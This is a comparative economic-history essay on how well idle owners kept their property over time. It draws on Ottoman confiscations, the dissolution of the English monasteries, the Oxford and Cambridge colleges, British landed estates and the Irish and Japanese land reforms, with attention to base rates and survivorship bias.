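In 1786 Sultan Abdülhamid I asked his grand vizier whether to confiscate the wealth of a major tax farmer in central Anatolia. The vizier advised against it because the family regularly supplied soldiers to the imperial army and no official sent from the capital could easily match its knowledge of the area. The family was safe because the sultan could not replace it, which is the same argument Veitch later made.

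Arslantaş used statistical models to see whether the same reasoning applied in the other cases. He measured a family's bargaining power mainly by whether it was prominent, as 135 of the 1,017 were. Prominence made no clear difference to whether the government sent an agent, but once the inventory was complete, prominent families had almost five times the odds of making a payment rather than losing everything. If an ordinary family had one chance of a settlement for every five of full confiscation, a prominent family with a similar estate would have had about an even chance of either. Arslantaş admits that a yes-or-no measure is a crude summary of relationships that lasted for generations.

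He found that the government was less likely to send an agent when the empire was suffering heavy casualties, although wars are supposed to make rulers seize whatever they can. Officials were busy with the war, and they needed the provincial families' troops and supplies. His estimate implies that the odds of dropping a case rather than sending an agent roughly doubled between the calmest year and the worst (8.852⁰·²⁹⁵ ≈ 1.9). He reports that sending an agent became almost nine times less likely relative to dropping the case, but that figure is for a one-point rise in his index of war pressure, which only runs from 0.007 to 0.302.

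The number of attempted confiscations generally rose after the Russo-Ottoman war of 1768–1774, while the proportion that ended in full confiscation fell in times of crisis. Nobody knows which change mattered more to the average family, so the lower proportion does not show that war made families safer. Arslantaş also concludes that families near the fighting were more likely to escape, but that result is shaky because his estimates of the effect of distance from a war zone point in opposite directions for attempts and for full confiscation.

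Seizing an estate was expensive because the government had to pay an agent and move the goods, usually to Istanbul. Transport by sea was cheaper than by land, so the sultan was less likely to send an agent the farther an estate lay from the capital and the major ports. Sultans were also keenest to seize estates early in their reigns. With each further year on the throne, the odds of dropping a case rather than sending an agent rose by about 7 per cent. Families who had been safe under one sultan were therefore most at risk soon after the next took over.

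Once the agent had listed an estate, the kind of wealth in it affected the outcome. Cash, jewellery, watches and slaves were easy to move or sell. In the 344 cases with enough information, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of such assets cut the odds of a settlement, relative to full confiscation, by nearly 40 per cent. The government was more likely to seize a valuable estate than to leave it alone, but for the most valuable estates it was increasingly willing to accept a payment. Arslantaş thinks this is because the richest families had the most bargaining power.

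*State predation in historical perspective* (Arslantaş, Pietri and Vahabi, 2019), a short theoretical paper, describes the sultan as caught on a "political Laffer curve". If he raised too little revenue, the state would collapse, and if he took too much, the elites would rebel and might remove him. Confiscation let him keep ordinary taxes low, but it also gave elites reason to hold wealth in "fugitive" forms, which are easy to hide or move, rather than in more productive, immobile assets.

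This is compatible with the finding that the government was especially likely to confiscate cash and jewels. Once the agent found hidden jewels, he could carry them off more easily than an orchard. The inventories list only what the agent found, so they omit any jewels that a family hid successfully.

The model also predicts that a sultan with weak finances will be more inclined to target politically powerful elites. This fits the broad trend, in which provincial notables rose from 13 per cent of the targets in the 1750s to around 40 per cent between 1780 and 1820, when the treasury was in serious trouble. Power could therefore make a family a target, but it also helped the family keep more of its wealth once the sultan had decided to act.

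### What the inventories leave out

The 59 per cent figure is the rate of full confiscation among recorded attempts. It does not measure an Ottoman official's overall risk of confiscation, because the data exclude officials whose estates passed to their children without an attempted confiscation. Arslantaş cannot say what share of all confiscations his 1,017 cases represent, since the government may not have made an inventory every time and some inventories have been lost. He also had to drop cases in which important information was missing.

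The 601 full confiscations work out at fewer than seven a year, but the rate of confiscation depends on the missing total of men whose estates could have been seized. If 40 men rich enough to interest the treasury died or lost their posts each year, the sultan would have taken everything from about one in six of them, compared with about one in sixty if there were 400. Both totals are invented, and confiscations missing from the sample would push either rate up. Estimating the real rate would require listing the people who held office in some year, such as 1750, and tracing what happened to each estate.

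Even the 59 per cent may be too high, because cases that the government dropped at once probably produced less paperwork than cases in which an agent spent months valuing carpets and chasing debtors. On the other hand, Arslantaş's model omits cheating by agents and armed resistance by families, although both occurred.

The same gap affects Arslantaş's conclusion that people in trade and industry were not under direct threat. Merchants were the targets in only 47 cases, or under 5 per cent. That would suggest they were relatively safe if they made up a much larger share of the wealthy, but the files don't show whether they did. Arslantaş also notes that European consulates sold legal protection to Greek and Armenian merchants by hiring them, on paper only, as translators. These purchases suggest that the merchants did not feel entirely safe under the sultan's protection alone.

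### Family endowments

A wealthy Ottoman could also protect a shop, bathhouse or orchard by dedicating it permanently to a pious purpose under Islamic law as a *waqf*, or endowment. After that, nobody could sell, divide or inherit it. In a family endowment, the founder reserved the income for his descendants, or made them its salaried managers, and named a charity to receive the income if the family died out. Because the founder no longer owned the property, it was not part of the estate that the sultan could claim when he died. A sultan who took it anyway would defy religious law and could expect opposition from the jurists.

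In return for this safety, founders gave up the right to sell the property or change its use, so endowments were a poor way to hold wealth that a family might need quickly. The protection was also incomplete. In the fifteenth century Mehmed II took over the land of many endowments for the state, and his successor gave much of it back. Henry VIII also seized England's monasteries despite their religious purpose. Arslantaş's figures cover estates that the government tried to confiscate, so they do not show how much wealth endowments protected from confiscation. The endowments that survived are easier to study than those that failed, because their managers had reason to preserve the founding deeds.

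### Selective confiscation and the heirs

In *Confiscation as Governance in the Ottoman Empire, 1750-1839*, Arslantaş (2026) argues that the government used müsadere, or confiscation, selectively to discipline its agents and redistribute offices and resources without breaking the alliances it depended on. Costs, the bargaining power of families and rivalry between factions influenced whom it targeted and how far it went. On this view, the sultan was managing people to whom he had delegated a great deal of power, a problem that other early modern rulers shared. Historians have often treated müsadere instead as a sign of despotism and an obstacle to capitalism.

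The outcomes support him. A ruler who took whatever he could would not have settled with a fifth of his targets or listened to a vizier's advice about keeping a useful family on his side. But selective confiscation offers little security to an idle owner, because if the government spares the families it needs, the losses fall more heavily on everyone else.

Mahmud II had partly broken the power of the provincial families by the 1820s, yet the number of attempted confiscations fell after 1820, and the state abolished the practice, known as müsadere, in 1839. If bargaining power were all that protected property, confiscations should have increased. Arslantaş argues in his thesis that the government no longer needed müsadere once the crisis had turned in its favour. A strong state may have less use for confiscation than a weak one, although some of the families most worth seizing from had already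 been ruined by then.

Ottoman officials governed provinces, collected taxes and sometimes commanded troops, so they are a poor match for modern rentiers. Their heirs are a closer match, because many confiscations took place after the official's death, when his widow and children had a claim to the property but often none of his power. If a son could take over his father's troops and local connections, the family still had something to offer the sultan. The children of a palace official in Istanbul usually had much less to offer. They also lived close to the treasury, and an agent could remove an inheritance of mostly cash and jewels within days.

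The data do not record what the heirs did for a living, so Arslantaş could not compare idle heirs with those who stayed useful. Belonging to a prominent family is only a rough guide to whether an heir was useful, since a powerful clan could shelter an idle cousin. These heirs also differ from someone who inherits shares, because most of the fortunes came from offices or tax rights that the sultan had granted, and he could claim to be taking back what belonged to the state.

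## English monasteries and colleges after 1535

New College, Oxford, has had an endowment since 1379, and King's College, Cambridge, since 1441. In 1535 the colleges were a small part of a much larger cohort, meaning all the owners of one kind at a fixed starting date. Hundreds of other religious and educational bodies also lived on land, rents and tithes, so the colleges' age alone is weak evidence that an institution can live on its property for centuries. Henry VIII had just broken with the pope, and that year his commissioners valued the Church's property throughout England and Wales. Historians can use their survey, the Valor Ecclesiasticus, as a starting list of owners.

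### The monasteries

The commissioners counted 650 monasteries and 22 cathedrals, according to The National Archives' *Snapshot of Tudor England in Henry VIII's 'Domesday'*. Catholic Herald's *The Dissolution of the Monasteries*, a review of James G. Clark's history of the period, gives roughly 850 houses and 12,000 monks, nuns and friars. The larger figure includes friaries, which lived mostly on gifts and owned very little, and this probably explains much of the difference.

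The historian Alexander Savine put the monasteries' gross income at £161,853 a year. In *God and Mammon* (2025), a doctoral thesis on the dissolution, Peyton equates this to about 4 per cent of English GDP in 1500. Three-quarters of the income came from land and other secular property, and most of the rest from tithes. By the 1530s the monks had largely given up farming for themselves, because rents were steadier and hired labourers were troublesome to supervise. Monks in the larger houses had several servants each and ate like aristocrats. The monks prayed and gave alms, but economically they were close to being rentiers, and they had no soldiers.

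In 1536 Parliament dissolved every house with an income below £200 a year, but only 30 per cent of these small houses closed that year (Peyton 2020, *The Dissolution of the English Monasteries*). The others successfully petitioned the Crown or paid a fine to stay open. For a few months it must have looked as though most of them had bargained their way to safety, as some Ottoman families did. The Crown then executed a few abbots for their part in a rebellion and pressed the large monasteries to surrender one by one. By 1540 it had taken every house, including the ones that had paid. Some cathedral priories, such as Canterbury and Durham, continued as cathedrals with ordinary clergy in place of monks, but none of the 650 houses survived as a monastery.

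The monks had people willing to fight for them. More than 10,000 rebels rose in Lincolnshire in October 1536, and the much larger Pilgrimage of Grace spread across the north less than two weeks later. Peyton finds that northern parishes with more monastic land were more likely to rebel, and rebelled sooner. The connection was much stronger where the land probably had tenants than where hired labourers worked it, which suggests that people feared eviction by a new landlord. Thousands of armed men therefore had their own stake in the monks' title, but this did not save the monks. The rebellion may even have hurt them, since some historians think it convinced Henry that he had to destroy monasticism completely.

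Historians disagree about how much Henry was motivated by money. He had spent his inheritance on wars and given up a valuable French pension to keep an ally. But he also closed the friaries, which had almost nothing to take, and monks had been among the leading critics of his break with Rome. Donors had endowed many houses so that monks would pray for their souls in Purgatory, and the new Church was moving away from that belief. The king no longer had much use for the monks, though they were still useful to tenants, travellers and the poor.

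The Crown sold most of the land within a few decades, largely to pay for war with France. One buyer was William Cavendish, a dissolution commissioner, who founded a landowning dynasty that still exists. Peyton compared the surnames of Devon buyers of monastic land with similar surnames and found that people with the buyers' surnames stayed richer well into the nineteenth century. Surnames follow families only loosely, and the buyers may have had other advantages that the comparison missed. Even so, some of the landed fortunes now cited as examples of secure ownership began with this seizure. Starting a cohort in 1550 instead of 1535 would change the same land from a loss to a success.

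### Pensions and other claims

The Crown did not leave the monks destitute. According to History Learning Site, the 1536 Act offered pensions to the heads of the small houses, while everyone else could move to a larger house or leave the religious life. Once the larger houses were closing too, ordinary monks and nuns had nowhere to move and also received pensions. A monk typically got about £5 a year. Nuns often got less, and the abbots of great houses got many times more.

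The monasteries' gross income had been more than £13 for each of the 12,000 monks, nuns and friars, although it also paid for servants, buildings and alms. The pensions were fixed while prices rose over the century, and they stopped when the pensioner died. A monk of sixty may have lost little in his remaining lifetime. But the monastery had been meant to last for ever, and anyone who would have joined it later got nothing.

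Some outsiders also had claims on the monasteries. A corrody was a yearly allowance of food and drink, which people often bought to provide for their old age, like an annuity. The 1536 Act preserved existing corrodies along with the dissolved houses' other debts, so these retirees could have better legal protection than the monasteries that fed them. People who lived entirely on a monastery's charity had no legal claim.

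### The chantries and the colleges' escape

A chantry was an endowment that paid a priest to say masses for the dead. An Act of 1545 let Henry VIII take over any chantry, hospital, free chapel or college he chose. In February 1546 the Crown issued 24 commissions to survey these foundations, each covering several counties. According to the Oxfordshire Record Society, the commissioners for Oxfordshire, Northamptonshire and Rutland included two bishops and the treasurer of the court that handled confiscated monastic land. Henry died in January 1547, before he had used the power on most of these foundations. Later that year, under his son Edward VI, a second Act condemned prayers for the dead as superstition and abolished the chantries, but exempted the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge.

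The Chantries Act of 1545 did not exempt the university colleges. According to a well-known story, Cambridge scholars saved theirs by appealing to Queen Katherine Parr, who persuaded Henry VIII to spare them and found Trinity College instead. Rex (2022), in *The University of Cambridge and the Chantries Act of 1545*, shows that the dates don't fit this story. On 16 January 1546 the Crown authorised letters to the vice-chancellors, and it let the university's own men carry out the Cambridge survey. The university did not write to the king until 13 February. Parr assured the scholars on 26 February that Henry would rather "advance learning" than destroy their colleges, but he had probably been planning Trinity and Christ Church since mid-1545.

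Rex gives much of the credit to Cambridge's friends at court, who arranged special treatment before the scholars knew they needed it. The university looked after such people, and its accounts from around the time the commission arrived include a large pike, a tench, a swan and some wine for two officials, North and Lee, at a cost of 15s. 8d. But according to the University of Cambridge, Rex also insists that Henry made the big decisions himself and wanted lasting memorials to himself in both universities.

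The survey gave the colleges a chance to show that they were useful. The three Cambridge commissioners, Matthew Parker, John Redman and William May, were all heads of colleges. They listed each college's property and spending and took a summary to the king. In Parker's account, Henry marvelled that so many people could live so decently on so little land. The commissioners had good reason to make the colleges look poor and busy, so this is weak evidence of how useful the colleges were. The men who inspected the monasteries in 1535 had sent back a scathing report on the monks' behaviour. In both cases, the Crown had a good idea of what the inspectors would report when it chose them.

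Crumb, in *Thomas Cromwell and the English Universities*, argues that the universities had been in greater danger in the 1530s, when Thomas Cromwell was Henry VIII's chief minister. Even then the Crown made concessions. An Act of 1536 exempted both universities from new levies and introduced royal lecturers.

Several monasteries and religious orders had their own colleges at Oxford, where monks studied alongside everyone else. None of these colleges, which included Canterbury, Durham and Gloucester, lasted long after the monasteries fell. This is partial evidence that teaching was not enough to protect a college once the king had decided to abolish its owners.

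The other colleges did much better. Excluding houses for monks, Oxford had 13 colleges in 1535 and Cambridge had 14. Of these 27, 24 still existed in 1550, or 89 per cent. Henry had absorbed King's Hall and Michaelhouse into Trinity, and had replaced the Oxford college then named after him with Christ Church. If the 650 monasteries are included, the share that survived falls to 24 out of 677, or about 3.5 per cent. This is the base rate, the share of a whole cohort that kept its property over a stated period. Including the chantries would lower it further, though adding the cathedrals would raise it slightly.

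Which figure is the better guide depends on what someone could have known in 1535. The colleges trained clergy and officials for the Crown, and their former students filled the court, so a shrewd observer might have expected them to do better than the monasteries. But he would have had no good reason to put their chances at 89 per cent, because one king made the decision and could have made a different one. The features that set the colleges apart also make them poor examples of idle owners, since their fellows taught and their patrons valued the teaching.

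### Wolsey's two colleges

Cardinal Thomas Wolsey, Henry's chief minister until 1529, founded a college at Oxford in 1525 and another at Ipswich in 1528. He paid for them by closing monasteries with the pope's permission, about 30 according to The National Archives. Thomas Cromwell, who later ran the general dissolution, collected the revenues for the Oxford college.

The Ipswich college was formally very secure. Victoria County History's *Colleges* (1975) records that Henry licensed the foundation, made it a corporation and confirmed the pope's grant of special privileges, all in 1528. Wolsey fell from power the following year, and the king claimed all of Wolsey's property. In November 1530 royal commissioners took the college's plate. They accused the dean of hiding £1,000 of the cardinal's treasure, did not believe his denial, and waited there for five days with two dozen men. In 1531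 Henry gave the site to one of his gentlemen ushers. He gave other parts of the property to Eton College, which still exists, and to Waltham Abbey, which lost its lands when he dissolved it in 1540.

The Oxford college was larger and much further along, with nearly 500 men working on the site in the spring of 1527, but it came close to the same end. Victoria County History's *Christ Church* (1954) says Henry probably meant at one point to demolish the buildings. In 1532 he refounded it as King Henry VIII's College. The college surrendered to him in 1545, and in 1546 he joined it to a cathedral as Christ Church. Hornbeck (2025), in *Remembering Cardinal Wolsey*, says that until the twentieth century the college celebrated the anniversary of the 1546 refounding and passed over the original foundation of 1525. Dating the college from 1546 leaves out the earlier period, when it was nearly lost.

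Wolsey's two colleges had the same source of money and lost their protector at the same moment. One survived because the king adopted it, and the other disappeared. This is what we would expect if passive title depends more on a protector than on charters. However, this is only one pair of cases, and an unusual one, because Wolsey had built up both endowments within the previous five years. That made it easy for Henry to treat them as a disgraced minister's property. Most Oxford and Cambridge colleges had outlived their founders by generations without losing their land.

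Henry VI had given King's College, Cambridge, 36 manors and eight church livings by 1453. After Edward IV took the throne from him, the Crown seized so much of this property that the college's annual income halved, according to *Keynes, King's, and Endowment Asset Management* (Chambers, Dimson and Foo, 2014). Henry VII and Henry VIII later supported the college, and it was the richest in Cambridge until Trinity was founded. Someone who counted only surviving institutions would record King's as a plain success.

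### France, Germany and Egypt

Later governments also seized or broke up endowments on a large scale. In November 1789 the French National Assembly, desperate for money, put Church property at the nation's disposal and promised in return to pay the clergy. The revolutionary government later sold the endowments of teaching colleges too, and in 1793 it abolished the old universities. French colleges had taught for centuries, just as English ones had, so an educational purpose was not enough to protect an endowment from a government that wanted to rebuild education.

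The German secularisation of 1803 had a different cause. France had annexed land west of the Rhine, and the German princes who had lost territory there wanted compensation. A settlement within the Holy Roman Empire gave them the lands of prince-bishops and abbeys, and let rulers take over the monasteries in their own territories. They had to provide pensions for the people they displaced. The settlement compensated the princes with the property of monks who had no part in the war with France. Edward I had probably made a similar bargain in 1290, when he expelled the Jews from England in return for a tax.

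Egypt is harder to classify. In September 1952, weeks after army officers overthrew King Farouk, the new government abolished family waqfs, the kind of endowment that had sheltered some Ottoman fortunes from confiscation. The assets became the ordinary private property of the founder if he was alive, and otherwise mostly of the beneficiaries. A count of endowments would show that every family waqf ended, even though many beneficiaries may have gained something they could now sell. But the government had also just limited how much farmland one person could own, so the largest beneficiaries stood to lose land they had just received.

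### What the surviving colleges earned

The English colleges that survived the sixteenth century did well for a long time. Until the late 1850s their statutes stopped them from selling land, so no generation of fellows could spend the endowment. Chambers and colleagues report that English farm rents rose eightfold between 1700 and 1850. The colleges did not collect all of this increase, because rents under many of their traditional leases were well below the market rate. When cheap grain from overseas arrived in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, farm rents fell by 30 per cent and King's income from property fell by 20 per cent.

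The economist John Maynard Keynes took charge of the investments of King's College, Cambridge, after the First World War. He sold a third of its property and put much of the money into shares. The part of the endowment he could invest freely returned 16.0 per cent a year over the quarter century to 1946, compared with 10.4 per cent for the British stock market. King's was lucky to have him. The larger Cambridge colleges did not buy shares until after the Second World War.

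In *The Rate of Return on Real Estate* (2021), Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner followed the property of four colleges (King's, Trinity, Christ Church and New College) from 1901 to 1983. They collected more than 50,000 yearly rent records from the colleges' archives and matched them with sale prices. After inflation and costs, farmland returned about 4.5 per cent a year and housing about 2.3 per cent. An earlier study had estimated 4.7 per cent for British housing over the same period. The estimates differ partly because the earlier study combined rents and prices from different sources and could not fully adjust for improvements in housing quality.

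Chambers and colleagues carefully estimate what property earned for owners who kept it. Their estimates cannot measure the risk of seizure, because the sample is four colleges that were rich in 1900 and had good archives. That choice is sensible for a study of returns, but it excludes every endowment that had failed by then. Two of the four, Trinity and Christ Church, received much of their original land from Henry VIII, who had taken it from the monasteries.

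No government seized these four endowments between 1901 and 1983, but 332 college-years without a loss are not enough to show that the property was secure. If each year were an independent trial, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no seizures with a risk of 0.9 per cent a year. At that rate, fewer than 3 colleges in 100 would keep their property for 400 years. The years were not independent, because all four colleges lived under the same state and a single Act of Parliament could have taken everything, so the record is even weaker evidence of security than this calculation suggests. If the risk of seizure had been 0.9 per cent a year, the expected annual return on college farmland would have been about 3.6 per cent rather than 4.5.

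## Landowners in Britain after 1873 and Japan after 1946

In the early 1870s the British government set out to list every landowner and how much they owned. Some landowners wanted the count because they expected it to disprove the radical claim that a few families owned most of the country. The Return of Owners of Land (1873) instead showed that about 4,000 lords and gentlemen owned half of England, according to Countryfile's *From the royal family to Danish billionaires*. Robinson (1983) describes it in *Landed* as the only national inventory of landowners apart from the Domesday survey of 1086. John Bateman used the Return to compile a list of the largest owners, and its third edition came out in 1883.

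F. M. L. Thompson (1990) notes in *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century* that the 1878 edition of Bateman's list has 2,512 owners with more than 3,000 acres in the United Kingdom, including 1,688 in England and Wales. Bateman couldn't know which of them would keep their land, so his list makes a good starting cohort.

Most of these landowners were rentiers. Jackson (1998), in *Rural property rights and the survival of historic landed estates*, cites an estimate that tenants farmed 90 per cent of agricultural land at the end of the nineteenth century. Landlords paid for improvements and collected the rent. They also had great political power. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons in 1880 came from the nobility or gentry, and the New Statesman reports that most of the hundred largest landowners sat in the House of Lords.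 Although they did no farming, they helped to run the state that protected them, so they were not fully passive owners in the 1870s.

### What became of 500 English estates

In *English Country Houses and Landed Estates* (1982), Heather Clemenson followed 500 English estates, each of more than 3,000 acres in 1880, to the late 1970s. Jackson and a review in the London Review of Books give her main results. The table's last column is the constant yearly rate of loss that would produce each result over a century.

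| Test applied around 1980 | Share that passed | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Family still owned some of the land | about 50% | 0.7% |
| Family still owned the house and at least 1,000 acres | about 33% | 1.1% |
| Great owners (over 10,000 acres) still had that much | 29% | 1.2% |
| Greater gentry (3,000 to 10,000 acres) still had over 3,000 | 19% | 1.6% |

Someone could quote this survey's 50 per cent figure to argue that old fortunes are secure, or its 19 per cent figure to cast doubt on that. Acreage is also an imperfect measure of wealth. Jackson points out that an estate would have had to grow greatly since 1883 to perform as well as an investment, so a family that kept every acre could still have become poorer.

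Pierce (2004), in *Survey*, repeated Clemenson's study about 25 years later and found that more than 40 per cent of the original estates still belonged to the same families. Pierce adds that nearly all the owners Clemenson had found were still there. If the share had fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, a fifth of those families would have gone, which doesn't fit "nearly all". Either the true share was well above 40 per cent or the two surveys counted slightly different things.

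Pierce reports that the number of great landowners halved between 1873 and 1980, while the area they held fell by only a third. The largest estates lasted best, so the result depends on whether one counts owners or acres. Clemenson used a stratified sample, drawn separately from different groups of owners. If it overrepresented the very largest, fewer than half of all the families on Bateman's list kept land. Smaller squires, with 1,000 to 3,000 acres, probably did worse still, but historians know less about them. Rothery notes that most studies of landed wealth examine a few families and pay little attention to the lesser gentry.

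Estimates of who owns England today leave out the families that lost their land, so they can't replace this kind of follow-up. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole puts the aristocracy and gentry's share at about 30 per cent, according to The Land Is Ours' *New Book*, and says it may be higher because the owners of another 17 per cent are undeclared. Pierce estimates that 700 aristocratic landowners hold a tenth. Thompson estimated that about as many families had estates of over 5,000 acres in the 1980s as in the 1880s, but some of the 1980s families were newcomers who had bought from families that failed.

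### Why English families gave up their land

The largest wave of sales came just after the First World War. In an early book, Thompson estimated that as much as a quarter of England changed hands within a few years. Nairn repeats this estimate in *Landed England* and calls the sales the greatest transfer of land since the dissolution of the monasteries. Unlike the monks, whose land Henry VIII took, these owners sold theirs, often to their own tenants.

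Some sellers were less desperate than they claimed. In 1910 the politician Walter Long told *The Times* that landowners without other income had to sell. Thompson calls this "mendacious", since Long was a railway director, chaired a brewery company and owned property in Canada. Others wanted a better return. In his second address under the same title (1991), Thompson quotes Evelyn Denison, who decided in 1847 to sell much of his land because it paid only 2 per cent and equally safe investments paid more. A survey of land would count such a family as a loss even if selling made it richer. The same goes for a family that sold fields to a builder at the edge of a growing city.

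Debt made the late nineteenth-century fall in farm rents, which also hurt the colleges, much more dangerous for landowners. If an estate brought in £10,000 a year and owed £5,000 in mortgage interest and allowances to relatives, a 30 per cent fall in rents would cut the owner's own income by 60 per cent, from £5,000 to £2,000. Some aristocrats had ruined themselves even before the depression. The Duke of Newcastle went bankrupt around 1870 with heavy racing debts and paid his creditors a quarter of what he owed.

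In England, death duties came closest to expropriation. The 1919 Budget raised the rate to 40 per cent on estates of £2 million or more, and the ninth Duke of Marlborough wrote to *The Times* that the heirs to such estates could not carry on. A family that paid 40 per cent at three successive deaths and rebuilt nothing would have 22 per cent of its fortune left. In practice, families put property into trusts or gave it away early. The duke's grandson still had Blenheim Palace and 11,500 acres in 1989, about half the land the family had owned a century earlier.

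*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), the broadest check on when peers lost their wealth, uses all available probate grants, the official valuations of what people left at death. Peers' average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. Business families with newer titles eventually fell to the level of the old landed families, which suggests that the main causes were taxes and politics that affected rich people generally, rather than anything peculiar to idle landowners. However, these figures exclude land in family settlements, the legal arrangements that many estates used to stop an heir from selling.

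No British government took the estates of English landlords as a class, even after their share of Commons seats had fallen to barely a tenth between the wars. This counts against the idea that owners lose their property as soon as they lose political control. But many of the survivors were also no longer idle. By the late twentieth century, up to 80 per cent of farmland was under some form of owner-occupation, and Jackson notes that many large landowners had taken land back from tenants to farm it themselves. Others, starting with the Marquess of Bath at Longleat in 1949, ran their houses as businesses open to paying visitors. The owners Pierce studied mainly credited their survival to professional training and modern management, so their record is a poor guide to what would happen to owners who could do no useful work.

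### The Irish purchases

Clemenson's sample also leaves out Ireland. The break-up of estates went furthest there and in Wales. Ireland had the same Parliament, but its landlords faced far more organised opposition. During the Land War of 1879 to 1882, tenants withheld rents and boycotted landlords and their agents. Parliament responded in 1881 by letting courts fix rents, and the first round of decisions cut them by around a fifth.

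Later Acts helped tenants buy their farms. Under the Wyndham Act of 1903, the state lent tenants the whole price, which they repaid over 68½ years, and gave landlords a 12 per cent bonus. Landlords could refuse to sell, but the prospect of more unrest gave them a good reason to accept. In 1923 the new Irish Free State made the sale of most remaining tenanted land compulsory and paid for it in bonds.

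Suppose a landlord collected £1,250 a year before the courts cut his rents to £1,000. He sells in 1904 for 22 years' rent, or £22,000, and the bonus brings this to £24,640. Invested at 3.5 per cent, the money earns him about £860 a year, and he no longer has to pay an agent or chase arrears. This is close to full compensation for an estate whose value Parliament had already reduced, but his income is nearly a third below his original rents. If he bought fixed-interest securities, he lost much more after 1914, because prices in Britain had more than doubled by 1920.

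This man's family would count as a failure in a survey of land but perhaps not in a survey of wealth. The Duke of Devonshire's family shows the opposite problem, since it would pass even the 10,000-acre test in Clemenson's survey despite having lost most of its land. The duke owned 198,000 acres in 1883, including 60,000 in Ireland. Thompson cites a newspaper guide that credited his successor in 1989 with 70,000 acres in three English counties, where the family had once owned 120,000.

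### Who had to sell in Japan

In 1941 tenants farmed 53.2 per cent of Japan's paddy fields and 37.7 per cent of its other farmland, according to *Economic Significance of the Land Reform in Japan*. Few had a written lease, and most could not be sure how long they would keep their fields. Ouchi, in *The Japanese Land Reform*, says that before the war nearly a third of Japanese farmers rented all their land and another 40 per cent rented part of it.

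After Japan surrendered in August 1945, General Douglas MacArthur commanded the Allied occupation. On 9 December he ordered the government to give "those who till the soil" a fairer share of what they produced. Japan's parliament was already considering a mild reform that would have let resident landlords keep about five hectares of rented land, but the occupation authorities thought this far too weak. *Land Reform in Japan* (Williamson, 1951) describes the extended negotiations that followed. A much stronger law took effect in October 1946.

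- An absentee landlord, meaning one who lived outside the city, town or village where the land lay, had to sell all the land he rented out.
- A resident landlord could usually keep one chō of rented land, which is just under a hectare.
- The state also bought land above three chō from owners who farmed for themselves.

The limits were higher on the northern island of Hokkaido. Local commissions, on which tenants had more seats than landlords, decided which fields the state would buy.

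The law penalised landlords for living away from their land, not for leaving the farming to others. A widow in Tokyo who owned half a hectare in her home village lost all of it, while a landlord who lived near his tenants could keep one hectare without farming any of it himself. Still, the law left most people who had lived on rents with very little to live on.

The Japanese government bought 1.74 million hectares in all, according to *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, by the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries. Tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's cultivated land before the war and about a tenth by 1950. Some landlords escaped part of the loss by taking fields back from tenants, legally or illegally, around the time of the reform. A study of what share of their land landlords kept would therefore need to start from a list made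 before 1945.

### What one landlord's payment bought

In the autumn of 1945, officials calculated land prices from the price of rice and the cost of growing it, and they kept the same formula until the reform was over. Meanwhile the government printed money to pay for subsidies and cover its deficits. According to Ohno (2024), in *Postwar Recovery, 1945-49*, this caused triple-digit inflation from 1946 to 1949, the worst in Japan's history. Ouchi gives the official price of 150 kilograms of rice as 150 yen when officials set the land prices, 4,600 yen in 1949 and more than 6,200 yen in 1950.

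Three hectares of average paddy produced about 9,000 kilograms of rice a year. Ouchi says that by 1950 the state's price for such land was worth about 5 per cent of one year's crop. For an absentee landlord with three hectares, that would have been 450 kilograms of rice, or about 18,600 yen at the 1950 rice price.

His old rent can be used for comparison. In *Land Reform in Japan*, Grad (1948) estimated the rent on 1.68 million chō of paddy at 17.47 million koku (one koku is about 150 kilograms of rice). At that rate, our landlord had received about 4,700 kilograms a year, roughly half the crop.

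| Official rice price | Rice that 18,600 yen would buy | Equivalent in old rent |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1945 | 18,600 kg | 4 years |
| 1949 | 607 kg | 7 weeks |
| 1950 | 450 kg | 5 weeks |

Inflation alone reduced the payment's value by almost 98 per cent between the first row and the last. But the price was low from the start. Thompson mentions a sale of 137,342 acres in Britain in 1919 that fetched about 30 years' rent, compared with four years' rent in Japan. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because wartime controls had already reduced the money that Japanese landlords received for their rice.

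The real value of a landlord's compensation also depended on when he was paid and whether he could spend the money. Third Bit's *Land to the Landless* (2026), a blog essay, says that the government paid in bonds, so prices rose before many landlords could use the money. Measuring the early payments against the official rice price also overstates their value, because people had to buy much of their food on the black market, where it cost far more.

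Many landlords sued, and in the 1950s Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the reform was constitutional. A landlord could therefore receive all the compensation legally owed and still lose nearly everything through the combination of expropriation and erosion.

Ouchi writes that millions of landlords who depended entirely on rents lost their livelihood, but this number seems too high. Even if there had been only two million, 1.74 million hectares would give each an average of 0.87 hectares, and few families could have lived on the rent from that alone. Ouchi also says that education helped many landlords get professional work or posts in village offices and farm co-operatives, although some became paupers.

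### What the reform cost Japan

Japan's land reform is a serious counterexample to Assadi's claim that attacks on property are always catastrophic. The reform took most of one idle group's property, and Japan later became one of the world's richest countries. *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan* (Kawagoe 1999) finds that the reform had little effect on farm output. Small tenants became small owners on the same plots, and output probably grew because farmers had better technical knowledge and could again buy inputs that had been scarce during the war.

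Ramseyer thinks the reform did real harm. He argues that leases let investors supply capital to farmers, so banning most leases made credit scarcer and more expensive. Areas with good access to banks grew fastest afterwards, which fits his argument, though they may have had other advantages. Ouchi, who admired the reform, concedes that tiny, scattered farms later held agriculture back. These harms were real but far less severe than the collapse Assadi describes in Soviet Russia. Japan's new government left factories and shops in private hands, and the former tenants became firm supporters of the conservative party.

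### Why the two countries differed

Landlords in both countries mostly left the farming to tenants, so idleness can't explain why Japanese landlords lost so much more than English ones. A more obvious difference is who made the law. English landowners dominated Parliament in 1880 and had decades to adjust as their influence shrank. Japanese landlords had enough influence after the war to get a mild bill in 1945, but the occupying army, which had no obligation to them, then demanded a harsher one. Third Bit says that American planners carried out a reform in Japan that they would never have considered at home.

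Fear of revolt also mattered. According to Third Bit, the Americans thought that rural poverty would help communists recruit, and had China in mind. About 70 per cent of Japanese farmers rented at least some land and so had something to gain from the reform. Ireland also had many discontented small tenants, and its landlords lost most of their land too, but they still had allies in Parliament at the time and got a far better price. The comparison suggests that pressure from tenants determines whether landlords lose their land, and that the landlords' political influence determines how much they are paid for it. However, it rests on only three countries, which differed in many other ways.

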